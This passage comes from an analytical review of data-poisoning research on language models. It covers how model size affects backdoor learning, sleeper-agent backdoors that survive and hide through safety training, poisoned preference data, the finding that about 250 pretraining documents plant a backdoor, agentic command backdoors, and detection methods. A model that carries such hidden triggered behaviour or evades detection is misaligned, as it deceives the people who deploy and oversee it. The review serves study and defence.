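|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.145 | 0 to 1 |
| Political bias | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.092 | −1 to 1 |
| Code backdoor | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.055 | −1 to 1 |

The effect on harmful requests is substantial, at about 15% of the scale. The other two effects are about 5% and 3% of their scales. The evidence that model size affects the backdoor is weak, judging by its p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if size had no effect.

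The p-values may also be somewhat too small. Results from related models aren't independent, so the regression groups them, but the paper describes the groups as single models in one place and as model series in another. If they are series, there are only eight, and a common correction for small numbers of groups would raise the first p-value from 0.001 to about 0.01 and the second from 0.022 to about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The finding on harmful requests would remain significant.

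The effect of model size did not clearly depend on the poison rate. After one pass, the effect was smaller at lower poison rates for harmful requests and political bias. After five passes, this pattern disappeared for harmful requests and reversed for political bias. Bowen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and warn that someone who plants text on the web might poison far less than 0.5% of the data.

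### Willingness and ability

A model's score for harmful requests depends on whether it answers and on how specific and convincing its answers are. Suppose poisoning makes a small and a large model each answer 60% of the requests. If the small model's answers average 0.5 for quality and the large model's 0.75, their scores are 0.30 and 0.45. The difference of 0.15 is about the size of the tenfold effect, even though both models became equally willing to answer. Subtracting each model's pre-fine-tuning score doesn't remove this difference, because a model that refuses nearly everything starts near zero whatever its ability.

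Bowen and colleagues deliberately included quality in their score, since misuse requires a model that is both willing and able. Their result is good evidence that a poisoned large model is more harmful than a poisoned small one, but weaker evidence that the large model learns more from the same poison. Counting refusals separately for each size would help settle this. The same problem affects the code backdoor, where the score includes code quality.

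They also fine-tuned four OpenAI models. At a 2% poison rate, GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor to a moderate degree, while most of the others did not. OpenAI hasn't published the models' sizes, but GPT-4o mini is presumably smaller than GPT-4o, so this is weak evidence against a simple rule that larger models are easier to backdoor.

### The Gemma-2 exception

In Google's Gemma-2 series, larger models learned less of the bad behaviour. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results. Even if all eight series had the same true trend, random error would give one of them the lowest estimate, and anyone who examined that series alone would overestimate how different it was.

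To correct for this, they used a method that pulls each series' estimate towards the average, pulling noisier estimates harder. Gemma-2's trend stayed negative after five passes, at −0.063 for harmful requests and −0.141 for political bias. The estimated probability that the true trend is negative was 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for political bias. It was only 64% for the code backdoor, so it is uncertain whether Gemma-2 is an exception there.

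Without Gemma-2, the positive trend was statistically significant on all three datasets after five passes. This adds little evidence, because removing the series that most contradicts a trend nearly always strengthens it.

The exception may have more to do with the smallest Gemma-2 model than with the larger ones. Bowen and colleagues found that the 2-billion version was more vulnerable than other models of similar size, and they suggest a possible cause is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's predictions. Google distilled the two smaller Gemma-2 models but not the largest, so the training method changes along with size in this series. Fine-tuning a distilled and an undistilled model of the same size on the same poisoned data would test this explanation.

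### Low-rank fine-tuning

Bowen and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a layer with a $d \times d$ weight matrix, the addition is the product of a $d \times 16$ matrix and a $16 \times d$ matrix. With $d = 4{,}096$, the full matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but the two smaller matrices together have only 131,072.

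The authors think full fine-tuning is unlikely to give substantially different results, partly because their method roughly preserves the relative number of trainable weights across models. This holds only loosely, because doubling $d$ makes the full table four times as large but the addition only twice as large. The larger models still had more trainable weights, but the difference was smaller than their total parameter counts suggest. Full fine-tuning might therefore show a stronger effect of size, though it also changes the training in other ways.

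All the models were trained with the same learning rate, which fell to zero over the five passes. A rate that suits a large model may be too low for a small one, so part of the difference between sizes could reflect the training settings. The experiments also can't show whether small models would catch up with longer training. For harmful requests, the effect of size was almost the same after two passes as after five, which suggests that the small models were not catching up quickly.

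### Why larger models might learn more

Bowen and colleagues offered two explanations but tested neither. The first is that larger models generally learn more from each example (they are more sample-efficient), which should apply to harmful examples as much as to useful ones. Wan and colleagues suggested the same cause for their first result. The second is that fine-tuning may undo safety training more easily in larger models. In that case, the poison would mainly restore behaviour that the developers had suppressed.

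Bowen and colleagues propose distinguishing between these explanations by testing whether model size has a weaker effect on the learning of harmless behaviour. An experimenter could mix 100 examples of an unusual but harmless habit, such as ending every reply with a proverb, into the same 5,000 examples. If larger models learned the habit faster than smaller ones, by a margin similar to that for harmful behaviour, sample efficiency would be the better explanation. If size had little effect on the proverbs but a large effect on the harmful answers, the safety-training explanation would gain support.

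The existing results give weak support to the second explanation. The effect was largest for harmful requests, which safety training targets most directly, but the three scores measure different things and are hard to compare. Sample efficiency also poses a problem for safety, because developers want it and can't easily remove it.

Some attacks may work only on models above a certain level of ability, instead of becoming gradually more effective as models get larger. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* cites work by Halawi and others on a form of malicious fine-tuning that first requires the model to learn a difficult new skill. GPT-4 learned the skill and then gave harmful answers, but GPT-3.5 could not learn it. A small model would look safe in a test of this attack only because it could not learn the skill.

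### Sleeper agents and safety training

Developers usually give a model safety training before release, so a backdoor from an earlier stage is useful to an attacker only if it survives that training. Fendley and colleagues call this persistence. The best-known experiment on it is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and others trained language models to behave badly only when a trigger appeared. One of their backdoors used the year stated in the prompt as its trigger, and Bowen and colleagues adapted their code dataset from that backdoor.

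Hubinger's group then applied standard safety training to the models. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which the model is trained to respond well to prompts found to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better without removing it. According to Bowen and colleagues, safety training removed the backdoor less effectively from larger models.

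If the trigger never appears during safety training, the model produces no bad output to correct, so the backdoor can survive, much as backdoors with rare triggers did in the federated word predictor. Larger models might keep their behaviour with and without the trigger more separate, so training on ordinary prompts affects the backdoor less. They might also have learned the backdoor more thoroughly. Comparing models whose backdoors were equally strong before safety training would help distinguish these explanations.

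Hubinger's group deliberately trained the backdoors into its models, with full control over the data and the training, like the dishonest contractor in the BadNets experiments. The results are evidence about how long a backdoor lasts once a model has it, but not about how much poisoned data an outsider would need to plant one, or whether that amount depends on the model's size.

Bowen and colleagues combine this result with their own and warn that sleeper-agent behaviour may become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow. Their evidence for easier insertion comes from their code backdoor, the dataset with a p-value of 0.129, and they call it suggestive but inconclusive. They also did not apply safety training to their poisoned models afterwards. Testing the whole claim would require planting the same backdoor in models of several sizes with a small amount of poisoned data, applying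 the same safety training to all of them, and measuring how much of the backdoor behaviour remained.

### Poisoned preference data

Developers also train models on people's preferences, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two replies to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score. The chat model then writes many replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

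Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who is one of the people comparing a chat model's replies. The attacker writes harmful prompts that contain a trigger and marks the more harmful reply as the better one. The aim is to make the model comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger but refuse other harmful requests. This goal is broader than that of most backdoors because the trigger must work on requests the attacker never wrote.

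One study simulated a poisoning attack by altering part of a public preference dataset and training reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on it. It measured how often the reward model scored the safer of two replies higher. Poisoning 0.5% of the examples (212 comparisons) reduced this share from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model favoured harmful replies only slightly. At 4% poison, the share was about 30%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall even at 10% poison, so the attack had behavioural stealth.

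The attacker needed much more poison to affect the chat model. Rando and Tramèr found that the backdoor survived the whole process only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, or roughly 2,100 examples. In the last stage, the attacker no longer chooses between replies, and the reward model scores whatever the chat model writes. If the chat model gives a harmful reply to a triggered prompt only once in a thousand attempts, training has few chances to strengthen that behaviour. More poison makes the reward model more confident and puts more triggered prompts into this stage. Training for longer or limiting the attack to one harmful topic reduced the amount needed.

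Even the 5% figure depends on two conditions that help the attacker. The developer reuses the same prompts in both stages, and the person who writes a prompt also judges the replies to it. Having different people write the prompts and judge the replies would make the attack harder.

Rando and Tramèr saw no clear effect of size in the reward models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters, and called for tests on larger ones. This doesn't contradict Bowen and colleagues, because the larger model was less than twice the size of the smaller. If the coefficient that Bowen and colleagues found for harmful requests applied here, the larger model would score only $0.063 \times \ln(13/7) \approx 0.04$ higher on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that a comparison of two models could easily miss.

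*PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on preference data, varies the learning method, model size, concentration of poison and trigger. The learning method could matter a lot because some newer methods train the chat model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. These methods skip the stage at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor tended to fade, so attacking them might take less than 5% poisoned data.

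## Pretraining experiments on language models

To poison fine-tuning or preference data, an attacker usually has to get into a collection that the developer controls. Pretraining data comes largely from the public web, so an outsider has a better chance of contributing to it. Experiments on pretraining are expensive because, to test one amount of poison at one model size, researchers have to train a language model from scratch and then post-train it to see whether the poison still affects the finished assistant.

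### Four attacks at the same poison rate

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In most runs, 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant, but didn't use the finished model's chat format, because a real attacker wouldn't know it. After pretraining, each model learned from examples of good replies and then from pairs of better and worse replies.

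| Attack | Intended behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Produce gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeat private text from the prompt | Yes | Leaked more than a handwritten attack on a clean model, except at the smallest size |
| Jailbreak | Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
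| Belief manipulation | Prefer one product, or state a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

Zhang and colleagues report success rates only for models after post-training. For models straight after pretraining, they give examples instead, because most of the attacks concern conversation, which those models can't do reliably. Readers therefore can't calculate from these experiments how much of each effect post-training removed.

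Denial of service was the strongest attack, and it still clearly worked at a poison rate of 0.001%, or 1 million tokens. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced gibberish no more often than clean ones, so the attack was behaviourally stealthy.

The jailbreak failed, although Hubinger's sleeper agents had kept their backdoors through safety training. One possible reason is that safety training directly trains models not to give harmful answers, but not to avoid gibberish after a strange string. The models may also have been too weak for the task. Their replies to triggered requests often became incoherent, so the poison changed their behaviour, but not in a way that would help the attacker.

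Only context extraction became clearly more effective with model size. Size could still affect the other attacks. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which was about 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest model but only 14 for the largest, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that incomplete training may have hidden a pattern.

### Medical misinformation

Belief manipulation needs no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the topic. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack by planting false medical information in The Pile, a public collection of training text. According to a summary by NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, corrupting 0.001% of the training data was enough to significantly raise the risk of medical harm.

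A rate that low can be misleading, because the poison competes mainly with unpoisoned text on the same subject. The study's supplement reports how often medical concepts occur in The Pile, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. Suppose a training set of 100 billion tokens includes 4 million tokens of unpoisoned text about one medicine, and an attacker adds 1 million tokens of false text about it. The poison rate is 0.001% overall but 20% for that medicine. In Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack on face recognition, the poison also made up a much larger share of the relevant examples than of the whole training set.

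A finished model can also pick up false beliefs when a developer trains it further on newer text. *Layer of Truth* reports that small amounts of poisoned text were enough to reverse factual beliefs during this kind of continued pretraining.

### 250 documents

If an attacker had to poison a constant share of the training data, large models would be hard to attack. At a rate of 0.1%, a training set of 260 billion tokens would require 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues asked whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough, regardless of the size of the training set.

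They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio, called Chinchilla-optimal, is an estimate of the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as many tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model and dataset, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

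The experimenters used a version of Zhang and colleagues' denial-of-service attack, which they could measure without post-training. They added the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded how much the perplexity of the model's output rose. When it rose by more than 50, the text was noticeably broken.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on every combination, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained

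$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

The table shows what share of the training data this was in each case.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
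| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest dataset is about 43 times the size of the smallest, for which 100 poisoned documents were too few. If the attack needed a fixed proportion of poisoned documents, the largest model would have needed more than 4,300, but 250 were enough.

Measurements during training support the same conclusion. A model that is halfway through its data has processed about half of the poisoned documents, however large the dataset is. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models. Each model had therefore processed about the same number of poisoned documents when the backdoor appeared, although the largest had processed far more clean text.

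The "near-constant" number of poisoned documents could still grow with the amount of data, because Souly and colleagues tested only three counts. The minimum for each combination could be anywhere between 100 and 250, so it could have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 while the data grew by a factor of 43. That is roughly the fourth root of the growth in data. At that rate, an attack that needs 250 documents among 260 billion tokens would need about 690 among 15 trillion, a difference that would hardly matter to an attacker who can post on the web.

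### Language switching and fine-tuning

Producing gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour to learn, so the same group also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an openly released model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its pretraining and included poisoned examples in the data. The poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

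The attack also needed more poisoned examples in total when they were packed more densely into the training data, perhaps because the model has to go through several updates in a row to learn the behaviour. Pythia updates its parameters after each batch of 1,024 pieces of text, so 512 poisoned examples affect only one update if they make up half of a batch, but about five if they make up a tenth of each batch. This probably doesn't limit a real attacker, whose few hundred documents would be scattered over the whole of pretraining.

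Another test varied how much clean text Pythia had already seen. The experimenters started from checkpoints saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 updates, then trained only on poisoned text. Four updates were enough for a high success rate from each checkpoint.

In fine-tuning, they could hold the model fixed and vary the clean data much more widely. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. Souly and colleagues summarise the results with the fitted formula

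$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, it gives about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. They warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so its exact form means little.

They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, and the number was similar for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had a much larger effect, and raising it by a factor of 16 reduced the number needed from 90 to 20. The number is therefore roughly constant across amounts of clean data, but it can change severalfold with different training settings.

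### Clean training after the poison

An attacker can't choose when a model trains on the poisoned data, and clean training afterwards may weaken the poison's effect. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 updates, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few runs to explain the pattern.

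In one of these tests, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor at first, but the model soon stopped reacting to them. The backdoor was then weaker but harder to discover by accident. Its effect on ordinary ability was negligible, as a poisoned Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean model on all eight standard tests.

The 72 models trained from scratch had no post-training, so they show that 250 documents can plant a backdoor but not that the backdoor would reach users. The group also simulated safety training on Pythia using 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, which reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples brought success below 30%. This was probably an easy test for the defender, because the examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, whereas real safety training may never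 address the behaviour an attacker has chosen.

### Weak dilution or faster learning

In most of the 72 runs, larger models were also trained on more data. The near-constant count could mean that neither model size nor the amount of clean data matters much. It could also mean that clean data dilutes the poison but larger models learn from fewer examples, and the two effects cancel out.

The runs with half and double the data vary the amount of data without changing the model, and they rule out the possibility that the poison required grows in proportion to the clean data. A model with 600 million parameters needed more than 100 poisoned documents among 6 billion tokens. Under proportional growth it would have needed more than 400 among 24 billion, but 250 were enough.

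Weaker dilution is still possible. If the minimum number of poisoned documents grew with the square root of the data, it might rise from 110 to 220 over the same range, and the attack would still fail with 100 and work with 250. Faster learning in larger models could then offset the remaining dilution. The backdoors appeared at similar points in training, which makes this less likely, but the curves were noisier with 250 documents than with 500.

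The fine-tuning runs are better evidence that adding clean data does little to dilute the poison. The amount of data increased a hundredfold at a fixed model size, and the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed. Each run used the data only once, so repetition can't explain the result, as it might in Carlini and Terzis's experiments on captioned images. If clean data has little effect, model size probably has little effect on these simple backdoors either, since otherwise the larger models would have needed noticeably fewer poisoned documents. But fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on language, so dilution may work differently in pretraining.

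Souly and colleagues think their results agree with Bowen and colleagues' finding that larger models are more susceptible, because the larger models learned the backdoor at a lower poison rate. That inference holds only if clean data dilutes the poison's effect at least somewhat. The results don't conflict with Halder and colleagues' law for the poison rate, because that law describes general damage to a model's ordinary predictions, not backdoors.

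### Opposite trends after post-training

Two studies tracked poisoned data through pretraining and post-training at several model sizes, and reached opposite conclusions about the effect of model size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) aimed to make models favour one company over a rival. They also estimated how much text from web comments reaches training sets. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) aimed to make a command-line agent run an attacker's command.

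| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 65, 150, 260 and 709 million, 1.3 billion | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion |
| Pretraining data | About 40 tokens per parameter | 100 billion tokens at every size |
| Trigger | None | A rare string, or an ordinary kind of file path |
| Post-training | Instruction tuning | Instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning |
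| Measure | Preference for the attacker's company, in points above a clean model | Share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries |
| Result with 0.1% poison, from smallest to largest model | +7.4, +5.6, +4.9, +0.9, +2.6 | Ordinary path: 13.1%, 51.9%, 92.7%. Rare string: 2.1%, 4.0%, 10.5% |

Graf and colleagues used three pairs of rivals, such as two carmakers. Each poisoned dataset contained 40 short questions and answers favouring one company, and these must have been repeated many times to fill the poison budget. To test a model, the researchers used new questions and compared the probability it gave to an answer favouring the attacker's company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped.

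Before instruction tuning, a poison rate of 0.1% shifted the models' preferences by about 19 to 21 points, with no trend by model size. At 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The larger models were trained on larger datasets, so the same rate gave them more poison, which may explain the difference instead of their size. The next table compares models that received similar amounts of poison.

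| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Poison rate | Shift before instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 |

In each pair, the larger model has 11 times as many parameters and about a tenth of the poison rate, but the shifts are nearly the same. Some pairs of runs match less closely, but the amount of poison predicts the shift much better than either the poison rate or the model size. This supports Souly and colleagues' conclusion with a different behaviour that needs no trigger, although the amount of poison here is measured in tokens rather than documents.

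Instruction tuning then removed more of the effect from the larger models. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%, even though the larger models had received more poison and might be expected to keep more. A possible explanation is that larger models learn more from the tuning data, which was the same for every size, just as they may learn more from poison. However, the remaining shifts are only a few points, averaged over three pairs of companies with 20 test questions each. At 0.001%, the shift after tuning did not decline steadily with size.

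### What 32 tries can hide

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison. One imitated conversations in which the assistant issues the command, much like Zhang and colleagues' poison. The other consisted of ordinary documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. The documents worked far better. With the ordinary file path as the trigger, they reached 92.7% in the largest model, while the imitated conversations reached 3.2%. The documents are probably also harder to filter, because they have no conversation format to detect.

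All the models were trained on the same clean text and the same amount of poison, so the experiment isolates model size better than most. For the success rates, however, the experimenters ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once. The table also gives the average success rate of a single try and the range over three seeds. All the figures are from after the last stage of training.

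| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 (%) | Range over seeds (%) | Single try (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path | 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.5–30.6 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary path | 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 24.4–83.5 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary path | 4 billion | 92.7 | 87.9–96.7 | 50.9 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1 | 0.0–3.6 | 0.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0 | 0.3–9.4 | 0.4 |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5 | 3.8–20.0 | 1.8 |

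Success rises with size on both measures, so the trend isn't a result of allowing 32 tries. But allowing that many tries makes the attack look more serious. A headline figure of 92.7% corresponds to about one success in two attempts, and 10.5% to about one in 55.

The two measures also show that success was concentrated in certain prompts. In one run of the largest model, the rare string worked on 3.96% of single tries. If every prompt had been equally susceptible, the share with at least one success would have been

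$$1 - (1 - 0.0396)^{32} \approx 73\%.$$

The actual figure was 20%, so a few prompts must have produced most of the successes. An attacker would therefore do better if the agent met the trigger in 32 different tasks than in 32 repeats of one task.

Hu and colleagues justify the measure by arguing that an agent in use would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This describes the risk fairly, but Souly and colleagues make no comparable allowance when measuring their backdoors, so the two sets of numbers shouldn't be compared directly.

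Without the trigger, the poisoned models' behaviour gave little sign of the attack. On trigger-free versions of the tasks, the finished poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of outputs, and clean models never did. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

### Similar amounts of poison, different results

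The lowest poison rate at which Hu and colleagues still saw any success was 0.0005%. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, that is

$$0.000005 \times 100{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 500{,}000 \text{ tokens},$$

only slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The results were very different. Souly and colleagues' models reliably produced gibberish, while the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, or in about 7 of every 10,000 single tries.

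The documents in this run were shorter, about 200 tokens each, so the 500,000 tokens made up 2,500 documents. With 250 documents, the agents never issued the command at any of the three sizes. But those 250 documents contained only about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the amount that worked for Souly and colleagues, so this result doesn't directly test their count of 250.

The command is also harder to learn than gibberish. Almost any random output counts as gibberish, but the agent has to reproduce one particular command in response to an unrelated task. It also has to keep the behaviour through three stages of post-training. These runs can't separate the two difficulties, because a model fresh from pretraining doesn't know the agent's format and rarely issues the command even if it has learned the link. Souly and colleagues left open whether complex behaviours need more poison. The agent results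 suggest they do, at least if the behaviour has to survive post-training.

The low-rate runs also weaken the claim that success always rises with size. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate in 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The datasets grew with the models, so dilution could have lowered the largest model's rate. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because each of these results comes from a single run. The middle model scored higher here than in any of its three runs with ten times as much poison.

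### Possible reasons for the clash

The later training stages don't explain why Graf's and Hu's trends differ. Graf and colleagues used only instruction tuning, but Hu and colleagues' models already showed the trend after that stage (14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0% for the ordinary path). The single-try figures make the difference in measures an unlikely explanation too, although it is hard to compare a small average shift in opinion with a command that either appears or doesn't.

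The poison's format clearly affects how much survives. Graf and colleagues' questions and answers resemble the imitated conversations that did poorly in the agent experiment. Even with those conversations, though, success with the ordinary path rose with model size, if only from 0.0% to 0.3% to 3.2%. A difference in format could therefore explain a weak effect more easily than a reversed trend.

The two studies' model sizes overlap only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues found most of the decline between 65 and 709 million parameters, where Hu and colleagues trained only their smallest model. At 0.1% poison, the effect was slightly larger at 1.3 billion parameters than at 709 million, though that could be noise. Survival might therefore fall with size among very small models and rise among larger ones. Zhang and colleagues' belief manipulation persisted in models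 of up to 7 billion parameters, which is some evidence that planted opinions don't disappear as models grow.

The planted behaviour itself seems the most plausible explanation. Instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, such as one about two carmakers, so a larger model that learns more from tuning may also lose more of a planted opinion. Clean tuning data doesn't pair the agent's trigger with a safe response, so it doesn't directly correct the backdoor. This explanation also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that safety training removed their jailbreak, which it trains against, but not their gibberish output. Researchers could test it by planting an opinion and a triggered command in the same models, from 65 million to 4 billion parameters, and giving them all the same post-training.

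### Larger training runs

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. The largest that also went through post-training had 7 billion parameters. Few outside researchers could afford to repeat the experiments at the scale of a leading commercial model.

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones still work at the end of training. For example, a trigger might make the model add a particular phrase to its reply. The experiment would measure persistence under real conditions without a separate training run. Researchers could also use the known backdoors in the finished models to test detection methods.

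## Tests of whether poisoned data and models can be detected

In most detection tests, researchers plant a backdoor themselves, so that they know the right answer, and then check whether a method finds it. A defender can look for poison in the training data, in the model's behaviour or inside the finished model. (A federated server can't see the data and has to rely on robust aggregation.)

### Spectral signatures

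Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search the training data with the help of a network that has already learned from it:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, including any poison.
2. For every example with a given label, record the activity $r_i$ of one of the network's later layers.
3. Subtract the average activity $\bar r$ for that label, and find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most.
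4. Give each example the score $((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v)^2$.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, do the same for the other labels, and train a new network on the rest.

The method works because a distant group of examples stretches the data towards itself. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples lies at a distance $\Delta$ from the others, it adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between the two groups. Suppose that poison makes up 5% of a class and lies 11 standard deviations away. It adds $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 121 \approx 5.7$ to the variance, while the clean images have a variance of at most 1 in any direction. The line towards the poison therefore becomes the main direction of variation. Tran and colleagues prove that the poison can be separated reliably if

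$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance within either group.

The method failed when applied directly to the pixels. Photographs differ so much in background and lighting that one altered pixel barely changes the variance. A network that has learned the backdoor amplifies that pixel, because the pixel alone predicts the label. The method therefore needs a network in which the backdoor is strong, as the results on CIFAR-10 show. In each of these tests, a class of 5,000 images received 250 poisoned ones.

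| Target class | Attack success before removal (%) | Poisoned images missed | Attack success after retraining (%) | Same test on a clean network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 99.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Dog | 89.8 | 7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cat | 83.3 | 24 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bird | 74.2 | 57 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The method missed more poison when the backdoor was weaker, but even the 57 remaining images were too few to plant it again.

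Clean-label attacks are harder for this method to detect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, with the poisoned class already identified. The defence flagged 135 images per class, but in most cases none of them were poisoned. Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 17, so the poisoned images must have looked more typical of their class than many clean images did. Qi and others (2023) later designed attacks to weaken the separation between poisoned and clean images in the network's representation.

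The method would also be difficult to apply to pretraining. Web text has no class labels for grouping the documents, and the guarantee requires more separation as poison gets rarer. For 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0000025, so the poison would have to lie about 1,500 standard deviations from the rest. The method might work with less separation than the proof requires, but probably not if the poison looks like ordinary text.

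### False alarms when poison is rare

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a collection of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 99% of them but also flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It flags about 248 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones, so only about 1 flag in 400 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 400,000.

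How much this matters depends on what the defender does with the flagged documents. Investigating 100,000 documents by hand would be very expensive. Deleting them all would remove only 0.1% of the data and leave two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Tran and colleagues' procedure also discards clean data. It removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images from every class, so with ten classes and 250 poisoned images, it removes 3,750 images to catch at most 250.

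Deleting suspicious documents is less attractive if the clean ones among them are unusually valuable, such as technical notes or text in rare dialects. The 99% figure is also optimistic. If a detector catches only half of the poison, the attacker can make up for it by posting twice as many documents.

### Testing the model's behaviour

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they don't contain its trigger. If a trigger occurs naturally in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ three-token sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take about four years.

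Monitoring the model's internal activity during these tests may not reveal a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined backdoored versions of BERT, an early Google language model. Their attention concentrated heavily on the trigger when it was present but followed a normal pattern on clean text.

A backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger, which helps testers find it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted triggers frequently work, and that in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful behaviour.

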